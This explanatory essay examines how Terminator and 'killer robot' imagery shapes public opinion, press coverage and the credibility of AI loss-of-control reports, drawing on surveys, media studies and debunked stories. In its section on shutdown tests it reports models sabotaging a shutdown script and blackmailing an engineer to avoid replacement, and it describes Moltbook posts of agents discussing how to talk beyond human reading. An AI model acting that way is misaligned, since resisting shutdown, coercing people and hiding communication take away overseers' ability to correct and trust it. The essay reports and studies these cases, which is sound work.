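Finally, Carpenter disputed the belief that *Terminator* references were needlessly scaring the public. The journalist Joshua Foust had argued that American science fiction taught people to expect the worst of autonomous robots. In Duck of Minerva's *Beyond robopocalypticism* (2013), Carpenter objected that audiences also love plenty of armed robots, including Data from *Star Trek*, R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and the Terminator of the second film, which has been reprogrammed to protect people. Readers replied that some of these machines count as good only because they fight bad ones. A list of friendly robots doesn't show which kind people think of when they consider weapons policy. A survey that Carpenter had already run provides better evidence.

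### Testing the label and the films

In May 2013, the polling firm YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans. A majority opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent were "strongly opposed". Carpenter had written two versions of two questions to test the effect of wording. The first question asked how people felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half the sample read a version in dry military terms about "weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second asked whether they supported a campaign against the weapons. Half read "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and half read "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

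The wording made almost no difference, and any effect fell within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that killer robots themselves frighten people, whatever they are called. A reader of her post raised the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make people take the issue less seriously. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect in either direction.

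This is the closest the episode comes to an experiment that could decide between the discounting and legibility views, and it deserves some weight. A label that sounds like science fiction didn't reduce support for the campaign. But the sample could reveal only fairly large effects, because with 500 people in each group and opinion split nearly evenly, a gap of up to about six percentage points can arise by chance. The average could also show little change if the name alarmed some readers and put off about as many others.

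Carpenter also used the survey to test whether films affected people's views of the weapons. She gave people a list of popular films and franchises, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. In 2014 she reported that the order made no significant difference, and that people who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed to the weapons than people who hadn't.

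Four years later, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in the journal International Studies Quarterly and summarised it for Good Authority. They describe a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, with the film questions again placed either before or after the others, so they were probably analysing the same answers more closely rather than repeating the survey. They again found no significant effect from the label or from asking about the films first. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and among the keenest viewers, being asked about the films first strengthened that opposition.

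Carpenter had reported that watching films made no difference, and Young and Carpenter then reported that it did, but the measures were different. People who have seen a long list of such films are fans, whereas so many people have seen *The Terminator* that having seen it does little to distinguish them. A question about films can also have more effect on a fan, who has dozens of plots to recall, than on someone who half remembers one film from years ago.

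Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the order of the questions, but people had chosen which films to watch, as they had with *The Day After Tomorrow*. Those who already distrusted machines may have liked stories about dangerous ones, which could explain part of the finding. The reminder's extra effect among fans is stronger evidence, because chance decided which fans were reminded, but it depends on far fewer people. If the keenest viewers made up a tenth of the sample, only about 50 of them would have seen the film questions first, and a handful of unusual answers would noticeably affect the result.

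Young and Carpenter took the results to mean that Americans dislike these weapons more because of the weapons themselves than because of scaremongering. The reasons people gave in their own words support this reading. Most opponents cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable for mistakes, or feared that tyrants could use the machines. Few mentioned science fiction. Opposition was highest among the well-educated, the well-informed and the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, so it was not concentrated among people who might know robots only from films. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found it strongest among active-duty troops.

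The absence of an effect from the film questions is weaker evidence than it may seem. Ticking off films in a survey is a much milder prompt than seeing a picture of a metal skull above a news story. Most of the people who didn't get the prompt had the Terminator in mind anyway, particularly those who had just read the words "killer robots". The survey compared people who had the films slightly more in mind with people who had them slightly less in mind, so it can't show what Americans would think if the films did not exist. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), said he was "continually struck" by the films' influence on the debate and wondered how it would have gone without them.

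Carpenter also asked people what they thought of a kind of weapon. She didn't ask whether they would believe a report that such a weapon had done something, or whether an official who acted on that report would look foolish. Someone can firmly oppose killer robots and still dismiss a report about them. So the survey counts against the idea that film references manufacture public fear, but it leaves the more important half of the discounting view, about credibility and standing, largely untested.

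### Carpenter and Horowitz on context

A label and a list of films barely changed opinion, but other information did. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of Carpenter's question with added scenarios. Among respondents given no scenario, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them, and the rest were unsure. Support was higher among respondents given reasons to want the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

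The phrase "public conscience" has a legal meaning. The Martens Clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where the laws of war have no specific rule. Human Rights Watch had invoked the clause against autonomous weapons. If ordinary people's revulsion counts as evidence of what the law forbids, it matters how firm that revulsion is.

Carpenter criticized the study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She thought Horowitz had asked leading questions, and that surveys of public opinion should use neutral wording and let people explain their answers. His scenarios presented the weapons' possible benefits as facts and left out civilian deaths and malfunctions, though people in her own survey had raised such concerns unprompted. Her deepest objection was that conscience is what holds people back when something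 forbidden looks useful. Some people will accept torture if a pollster tells them that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works, but she didn't think this showed they had no moral objection to it.

Horowitz (2016) replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had chosen favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. If even the promise of safer troops had not changed their minds, that would have been strong evidence of a deep objection. Some respondents had also read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He agreed that scenarios in which the weapons did worse would probably increase opposition. But he doubted that a neutral question would reveal people's real views any better, because most people know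 little about the subject, and politicians and campaigners will be framing it for them by the time it matters.

In a comment beneath the reply, Carpenter said she objected not to survey experiments but to what Horowitz inferred from this one. She had the better legal argument, since a scenario built around military advantage does test how far people will set their scruples aside. Horowitz had the better political argument, because a government that wants such weapons will certainly mention its soldiers' lives, and public opposition that fades when it does so is a poor basis for a treaty. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from February 2026, addresses the same disagreement and notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval.

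Horowitz's results, compared with the tests of the label and the films, suggest that people respond more to what a weapon would do than to what it is called. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed. If the same is true of AI, a report's account of what the system did and whom it harmed should affect readers more than a Skynet joke in the headline. His study also shows that public opinion can still change even if film references don't move it.

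### Where the talks stood in 2026

The talks were still under way in 2026, twelve years after the first meeting. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, had said progress was urgently needed. The group was working on a non-binding text, and by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). On September 4 the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

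At a five-day conference in November, states then had to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On November 21, after the talks ran into overtime, the states settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They have not agreed on its content or legal status. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year.

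By 2026, at least some of the coverage had stopped using pictures of Terminators, though the two examples here are too few to show a trend. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) had a photograph of a strike drone near the front line in Ukraine, and Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) had one of the avenue of flags outside the UN building in Geneva. Both headlines still included "killer robots" as an ordinary name for the subject.

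The talks stalled even so, for reasons that had little to do with films. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of such weapons, want fewer limits on building them. A government that wants this would resist a treaty however dignified the campaign for it had been. More than 70 governments had come to support negotiating after more than a decade of Terminator headlines, so the imagery can't have stopped officials from taking up the subject.

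It is just as hard to credit the imagery with how far the talks got. The campaign had a memorable name, but it also had Human Rights Watch, existing law to appeal to, and militaries that were visibly developing the technology. There was no otherwise identical campaign with a plainer name to compare it with. The films' clearest effect came before the diplomats met, when disarmament groups turned Sharkey's committee away for fear of sounding like science fiction. That delayed the campaign by a few years but did not keep it off the UN's agenda.

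## Press stories of runaway AI, 2014 to early 2026

Many AI researchers thought newspapers covered AI in general in the same spirit as the Geneva talks, which the papers had illustrated with stills from *The Terminator*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University became one of the best known of these critics. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, he set out to catalogue journalists' usual failures, such as not distinguishing real technology from fiction. He argued that voters and politicians who don't understand machine learning can't be expected to regulate it well. Rasmus Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, heard a cruder version of the complaint in private. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he recalls computer scientists describing the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots".

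If they were right, a true report of an AI escaping control would appear in a press already full of Skynet imagery. Several research teams have counted what the press published, and most found less dramatic coverage.

### Counting the Terminators

In 2020 Garvey and Maskal used the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief, common among scientists, that Terminator-style coverage is to blame for the public's worries about AI. They thought this belief could put scientists off talking to journalists. They tested it with Google software that scores how positive or negative a text is. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018, or in a broader set of articles from three months of 2017 and 2018.

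Scoring an article's tone is a rough way to test a complaint about imagery, because an admiring article can appear under a picture of a metal skull and a gloomy one may be about biased hiring software. But other methods have produced similar results. Nielsen cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 published studies. Most of the research described a steep rise in coverage, "largely positive evaluations" and an emphasis on economics. Nielsen also describes a 2018 study from his own institute in which nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI were tied to a company's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

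*Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) used software to sort 4,968 articles published in Germany from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics, and found that an economic view of AI dominated. Medical coverage was even more positive. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a study of mostly British newspapers, found that 78 of 90 articles were positive and four were negative.

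Two American studies offer more support for complaints about this coverage. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined 30 years of New York Times coverage and found that hopes for AI in healthcare had grown, but so had concern about losing control of it. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small content analysis of three newspapers and a cable channel, found that the two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science", though most items were positive.

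The largest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched those articles for phrases that framed AI as a race between rivals, killer robots, the end of work, or an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of these frames. The race frame appeared 1,702 times and the killer-robot frame 480 times. The share of AI articles that used the killer-robot frame peaked in 2015, when the campaign for a treaty was most active with the press, and had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2020.

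The CSET team concluded that more than 95 percent of the articles had no identifiable frame, and many were plain financial reporting. This is good evidence that most writing about AI is dry, but weaker evidence about films, because the search terms for killer robots include "laws of war", "Martens Clause" and "existential risk", but neither "Skynet" nor "Terminator". An article about treaty law therefore counted toward the frame, while a Skynet joke about a chatbot could be missed. The frame was also unevenly spread. The New York Times accounted for 121 of the 480 uses, about a quarter, and used it more than any of the other three. A reader of that newspaper could reasonably have had a different impression from someone who read the whole corpus.

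Most of these researchers counted words, although the complaint is largely about pictures. On AITopics, a website that collects news about AI, robots were the most common kind of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. In six German national newspapers and magazines, robots fell from 16 percent of the things pictured with AI articles in 2019 to 7 percent in the year after ChatGPT's launch. People made up close to half in both periods, and they were usually the people the article was about. Nearly all the robots in the later period, though, were the familiar humanoid kind.

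### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They write in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but by their own counts the average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold.

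Software then labelled each sentence that mentioned AI with its speaker, its topic and the kind of situation it described, such as a warning. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings' share of all labels roughly tripled. Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from the earlier half and about two thirds of those from the later half. In the rest, AI was fighting the danger or the sentence was neutral. Because the software had already linked all 400 sentences to danger, this doesn't mean that two thirds of the coverage was alarming.

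Much of the new alarm concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, and little of it was about machines escaping control. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to around 30 percent of the danger-related sample, and readers warned of an unnamed danger may well imagine one from a film. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, made up about 1.9 percent of the total both before and after the launch, but their number rose from 15 to 100. Readers of general news were therefore more likely than before to come across the idea, although it was no more common within AI coverage.

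Coverage is also more alarming in some countries than in others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the share of articles on each type of AI risk across countries and found significant differences for every type except privacy and security. *The guarded engagement loop* summarizes a global study of headlines, which found that about 24 percent were negative in richer countries. Most headlines worldwide were neutral, but more were negative than positive, which suggests that the older finding of positive coverage no longer holds everywhere.

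Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether gloomy coverage reflects a particular fear of AI. They used two language models to write out the moral of each story in a sample of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects. The AI articles came from 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than articles from the other regions to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' general tone. They also estimated that North American articles were negative less often when they were about AI (about 33 percent) than when they were about other subjects (about 41 percent).

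A story's tone is separate from whether it blames the machine or its makers. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of people who work in AI. One of the main disputes they identify is where AI systems fall between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind". They also found that people use such frames partly to decide who is responsible for what AI does. A headline that mentions Skynet frames the system as a digital mind.

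On average, then, the scientists' complaint was wrong. But none of these counts is weighted by readership. In the CSET corpus, the source that used the four frames most often was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, and a widely shared report of a robot rebellion counts as much as a note on quarterly earnings. The stories that Lipton and others had in mind were few but spread widely.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

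In June 2017 Facebook's researchers published a blog post about pairs of chatbots that bargained over how to divide a set of hats, balls and books. Each item was worth a different amount to each bot. Nobody had required the bots to use comprehensible English, and they drifted into a repetitive shorthand. One repeatedly wrote "Balls have zero to me to me".

The alarming version of the story appeared about six weeks later. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that journalists became excited on Monday, July 31, by claims that Facebook had scrambled to shut the bots down. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists several headlines, including "Stopping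 a Skynet scenario before it begins".

The bots did develop an odd shorthand, but the reports of panic were false. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, had explained that the team changed the experiment because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The bots had not disobeyed anyone. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, pointed out that the researchers had reprogrammed them and that bots had developed private codes before.

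The Register quickly published a correction, on August 1. By the next day, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), the BBC had sent a technology reporter to look into the story and traced the British headlines to that one post from June. The Independent, which had run the story, put its clarification in brackets in the middle of the article, where people who read only the headline would not see it. Netimperative reported that Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Oscar Schwartz wrote in a 2018 Guardian essay, excerpted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, that Lipton had watched the story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap". A year after the correction, the episode was still the standard example of bad AI journalism.

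### The drone that killed its operator

The next story originated with a military officer rather than a careless tabloid. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on the future of air combat, which had 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. He described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone was rewarded for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when told to spare a target. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

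According to *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, the society published this in its highlights of the event under the heading "Is Skynet here already?". A respected professional body was making the comparison, based on an account from an officer whose job was testing military AI. Other outlets made the comparison without the question mark. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said the Air Force had had "their own Terminator movie moment".

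No such simulation had taken place. On June 2 the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) that the service had not conducted any such simulations. Full Fact wrote in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it couldn't verify every simulation the military might have run, but that with the original source withdrawn it saw no evidence that this one had happened.

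The claim kept circulating despite the society's notice of June 2. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, traced one version to an Instagram video posted that day, in which the drone "had a mind of its own". Fact-checkers were still addressing the claim on June 5.

Hamilton had also said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". The retraction did not resolve the problem he was describing, instrumental convergence. But people who saw the retraction learned that an official had told an untrue story about Skynet, so the next officer to raise the same problem would have to overcome their doubts.

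### Models that resisted shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a California nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some OpenAI models would interfere with attempts to switch them off. The models were working through simple maths problems when they received a warning that the computer was about to shut down. Without any instruction to allow this, the model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

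Both results were true. Nobody had to retract them, and other teams could run similar tests. The researchers had staged the situations to see what the models would do, and no real company was at risk. The tests were not loss-of-control episodes by the definition used here, because the experimenters could stop everything at any point.

Some coverage misstated or left out details of AI safety tests. A Wall Street Journal opinion piece in June 2025, headlined "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", opened by saying that a model had rewritten its own code to avoid being shut down. The model, OpenAI's o3, had tampered with a small script in the test environment, not its own code. Anthropic described the fictional setting of its blackmail test in detail, but people left it out as they passed the result on.

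Sceptics made a better objection, that the models might have been confused about which instruction mattered more. In July two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reran Palisade's test with a clear statement that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. Some still interfered with the shutdown, though how often depended heavily on the model and the wording. The finding was real but its meaning was disputed, which is hard to convey when correcting a headline. A reader who hears that "it was only a test" may dismiss the story along with the one about the drone, although the drone test never took place and Palisade's results are therefore a very different kind of evidence.

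### Moltbook

Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, resembled the discussion forum Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post, while people could watch. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion, debated whether they were conscious and discussed how to talk where humans couldn't read their messages. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible thing he had seen recently that came close to a science-fiction takeoff.

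Moltbook was a real site and many of its agents were real, but there was no reliable way to tell which posts agents had written. Wiz, a security company, found that the site had left its database open, so that outsiders could have changed posts, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, investigated three of the most widely shared screenshots of agents plotting private conversations. He traced two to the accounts of people who were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

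This correction came within days, partly from someone who had reason to want the alarming version to be true. Karpathy also conceded that much of the site was spam and scams, but maintained, with some justification, that so many connected agents were something new. The open database was a security failure that exposed people's email addresses and the keys to their agents. It got less attention than the religion, perhaps because films had not made that kind of failure familiar.

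The false part differed from story to story. The drone simulation never happened. Facebook's bots were real but never escaped control. People had written or faked some of the best-known evidence from Moltbook. The shutdown tests happened as Palisade described them. A reader who remembers all of these as "Skynet stories that turned out to be nothing" is wrong about at least the shutdown tests, which most resemble what came later.

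### How false alarms weaken the next report

A careful reader who has seen several false reports can reasonably discount a new one on grounds of probability. People using the silliness heuristic, as Sandberg described it, may reach a similar conclusion, but they do so by judging the claim on its surface features.

Take an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Before seeing any report, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some particular AI system has escaped control. If it has, there is a 0.8 chance that a news report says so. If it hasn't, there is still a 0.1 chance of such a report, through error or exaggeration. The report is thus eight times likelier if the escape is real. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief after seeing it should be

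(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47 percent.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 have escaped control. The press reports eight of those escapes, but also wrongly reports that nine of the other 90 systems have escaped. Eight of the 17 reports are therefore true.

Suppose false stories circulate three times as often when they resemble a film, because editors like them and people share them before checking. The chance of a false report rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The 90 systems that haven't escaped now produce 27 reports instead of nine, so only eight of the 35 reports are true. The probability that a given report is true is now about 23 percent, half of what it was, even though real escapes are reported as reliably as before.

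Extra false reports make reporting less credible, but science-fiction imagery doesn't necessarily produce them. If Skynet headlines helped true and false stories spread equally well, a report would still be eight times as likely to appear if the event had happened as if it had not, and the reader would have no reason to discount it. Discounting is justified only if film-like stories are false more often than plain ones. The Facebook and drone stories make that easy to believe, but people remember them because they were notorious mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

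Independent confirmation restores most of the credibility lost to false alarms. Suppose the reader, who now puts the probability of an escape at 23 percent, learns that an outside investigator has confirmed it, and that such a confirmation is 20 times more likely if the escape is real. The odds rise from 8:27 to 160:27, or about 86 percent. A reader of the press with fewer false alarms, who started at 47 percent, would end up at about 95 percent. The false alarms therefore lower the reader's estimate by 24 percentage points before the confirmation and by about 9 after it.

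Confirmation has to be independent. Dozens of headlines about Facebook's bots came from one blog post, and the drone story came from one talk, so later articles added almost no evidence. Wiz's examination of Moltbook's database was far stronger evidence than another screenshot, and so was a second laboratory's attempt to repeat the shutdown test. A victim that found an intruder in its own systems would be an even better source.

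An official who thinks there is a 23 percent chance that a company has lost control of a system has ample reason to call the company. If real episodes became common enough to raise the starting figure from 10 to 30 percent, the same unconfirmed report from the same unreliable press would raise the reader's estimate to 53 percent.

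## Experiments on how alarming portrayals affect audiences, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, several research teams have studied how readers react to alarming material about AI, mostly through survey experiments. In general, a text's claims about AI have affected readers more than the pictures or vocabulary used to present them. The researchers have learned much less about whether people believe what they read.

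### A frightening text and a frightening picture

Lucy Obozintsev's experiment for the thesis *From Skynet to Siri* used a New York Times article about software that reads people's emotions. In March 2018 Obozintsev edited the article into four versions, which stressed the software's benefits, its dangers, both or neither. The alarming version used the "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as releasing dangers that people can't control. The dangers here were that insurers might charge customers more if they seemed depressed and that employers might give bored staff extra work, and neither involved a machine escaping or disobeying anyone.

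The 176 students rated their hope, enthusiasm, worry and fear on four-point scales. They also said how safe they thought AI was and how worried they were that it could threaten the human race. The alarming version made no detectable difference to any answer. The only significant result was that combining the dangers with the benefits produced stronger positive feelings. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more credible. That may be so, but Obozintsev ran about three dozen statistical tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. Obozintsev also did not check whether the students had read the article.

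Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard about AI. Most wrote about a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had been given. One wrote "Robot apocalypse" and another "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Obozintsev thought the students already associated AI with danger so strongly that a frightening article added nothing. Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons had a similar weakness.

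*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) came closer to testing the effect of Skynet imagery. In a nationally representative American survey, some people read a sentence saying that AI could make life safer and better, and others read one saying that it brought many dangers and could end humanity. People also saw a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing film AI, such as Skynet or Ultron (the villain of an *Avengers* film), or saw no picture. Everyone then gave an opinion on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

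In an experiment reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), 55 percent of people who read an alarming sentence about AI supported its development, compared with 59 percent of those who read a hopeful one and 58 percent of those who read neither. Pictures alone made no difference, but support was lowest among people who got the alarming sentence with a menacing picture and highest among those who got the hopeful sentence with a friendly one.

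This result counts a little against the discounting view. If a picture of Skynet made a warning look silly, people who saw the two together should have been less affected by the warning, but they were the most affected. The evidence is weak, though. If the experiment used all 1,936 people who took the survey's first round, each combination of text and picture had only about 160 people. The warning was also a general one about the future, and Bingaman and colleagues asked people whether they supported AI, not whether they found the warning credible.

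### People who watch science fiction

Brewer and colleagues studied the effect of regular film viewing, which exposes people to far more than a single picture in a survey does. They surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Participants chose what to watch, so this was not an experiment, but measuring how each person's opinion changed avoided some of the confusion that comes from comparing fans with everyone else at a single moment.

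Frequent viewers of science fiction did not become more or less supportive of AI than other people (the average effect was 0.02 points on a five-point scale for each step up in how often people watched, with a standard error of 0.03). People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely followed it, which Brewer and colleagues attribute to the mostly positive coverage at the time.

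The results differed between groups. Based on the study's coefficients, each step up in viewing was associated with a rise of about 0.2 points among people who followed technology news almost daily but rarely talked about technology, and a fall of about 0.25 among people who talked about it almost daily but rarely followed the news. Conversation may reinforce a film's warning, and favourable news may weaken it. These differences deserve little weight, because adding these combinations to the analysis explained less than one percent more of the variation in people's opinions.

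Asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, only 35 of the survey's 1,936 respondents, fewer than one in fifty, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Robots were mentioned by 554 and some piece of science fiction by 203. The Terminator came up far more often among Obozintsev's students, although they had just read an article about AI. People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than those who didn't, whereas people who described AI as dangerous or out of control were about a quarter of a point less supportive. This suggests that a person can think of the film without drawing a conclusion from it, much as Yudkowsky described.

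### Longer warnings

The researchers who found the clearest effects gave people more to read. In May 2024, they questioned about 3,000 Americans for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for jobs, medicine, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on the risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

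On seven-point scales, readers of the alarming article expected AI's effects on those areas and on their quality of life to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did. The hopeful article shifted the same expectations half as much in the opposite direction. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points among those who read about the risks, and support for federal regulation rose by 0.21. The hopeful article did not reduce support for regulation.

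Alarm increased support for government action, but only by about a third as much as it reduced support for the technology. Many people may already have wanted regulation, which would have left less room for a rise. The alarming article also made readers more likely to think that science creates new problems and that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. An official hoping to use public alarm might welcome the extra caution, but not the loss of faith in science if they then need people to trust a technical inquiry.

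Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about AI ending humanity distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, as critics of those stories often argue. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, people read headlines about catastrophic risk, AI's immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more in any case.

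This weakens the practical objection that alarming imagery distracts the public from other problems, since people can apparently add a worry without dropping another. Ministers, however, have limited time, and any they spend on rogue AI leaves less for problems such as biased software.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested still longer material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked Americans with no background in computer science for their views before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as he left Google, and Anthropic's account of the test in which its model resorted to blackmail.

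In a study by Hou and colleagues, people who read an alarming portrayal of AI then rated its effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing could make AI safe fell by 0.32 points. Both ratings rose slightly among people who read neutral explanations of AI instead. Fear may therefore fail to build support for safety measures, because alarmed readers may decide that the measures won't work. But the study did not ask whether people wanted more testing, so the readers who lost confidence may have concluded either that testing is useless or that it needs to be much better.

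The result on loss of control is harder to interpret because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier statements were fairly mild, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI for important decisions. The later ones were stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement that humans might lose control of AI therefore fell in every group. Among readers of the Doomsday packet it fell from 3.21 to 3.07, a change that Hou and colleagues classed as inconclusive. It fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two groups that read neutral material on chatbots, and by about 0.7 points in the groups that read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The drop of 0.14 among Doomsday readers was the smallest, which suggests that the packet made them more worried about losing control than they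 would otherwise have been.

### Wording that gives the machine a mind

Hou and colleagues used most of their participants to test a subtler feature, humanlike language, which critics worry misleads readers about what AI can do and who is responsible for it. The researchers took published articles about chatbots and recommendation systems and edited each into two versions with the same content. In one article about chatbots, the humanlike version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

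The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For worry about losing control, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had the kind of effect the researchers considered plausible. The figure was similar for how much responsibility people assigned to the AI itself when it caused harm. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, they found no good evidence of an effect on any of their 13 measures.

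The study by Hou and colleagues is the closest test so far of whether humanlike language shifts blame from companies to machines, and it suggests that verbs like "think" and "decide" have little effect on their own. A name like Skynet could still have an effect, because it evokes a whole plot, including a motive and an ending. Hou and colleagues tested participants in only a single sitting. They allow that repeated exposure might matter, and that even a small effect could add up across a large population.

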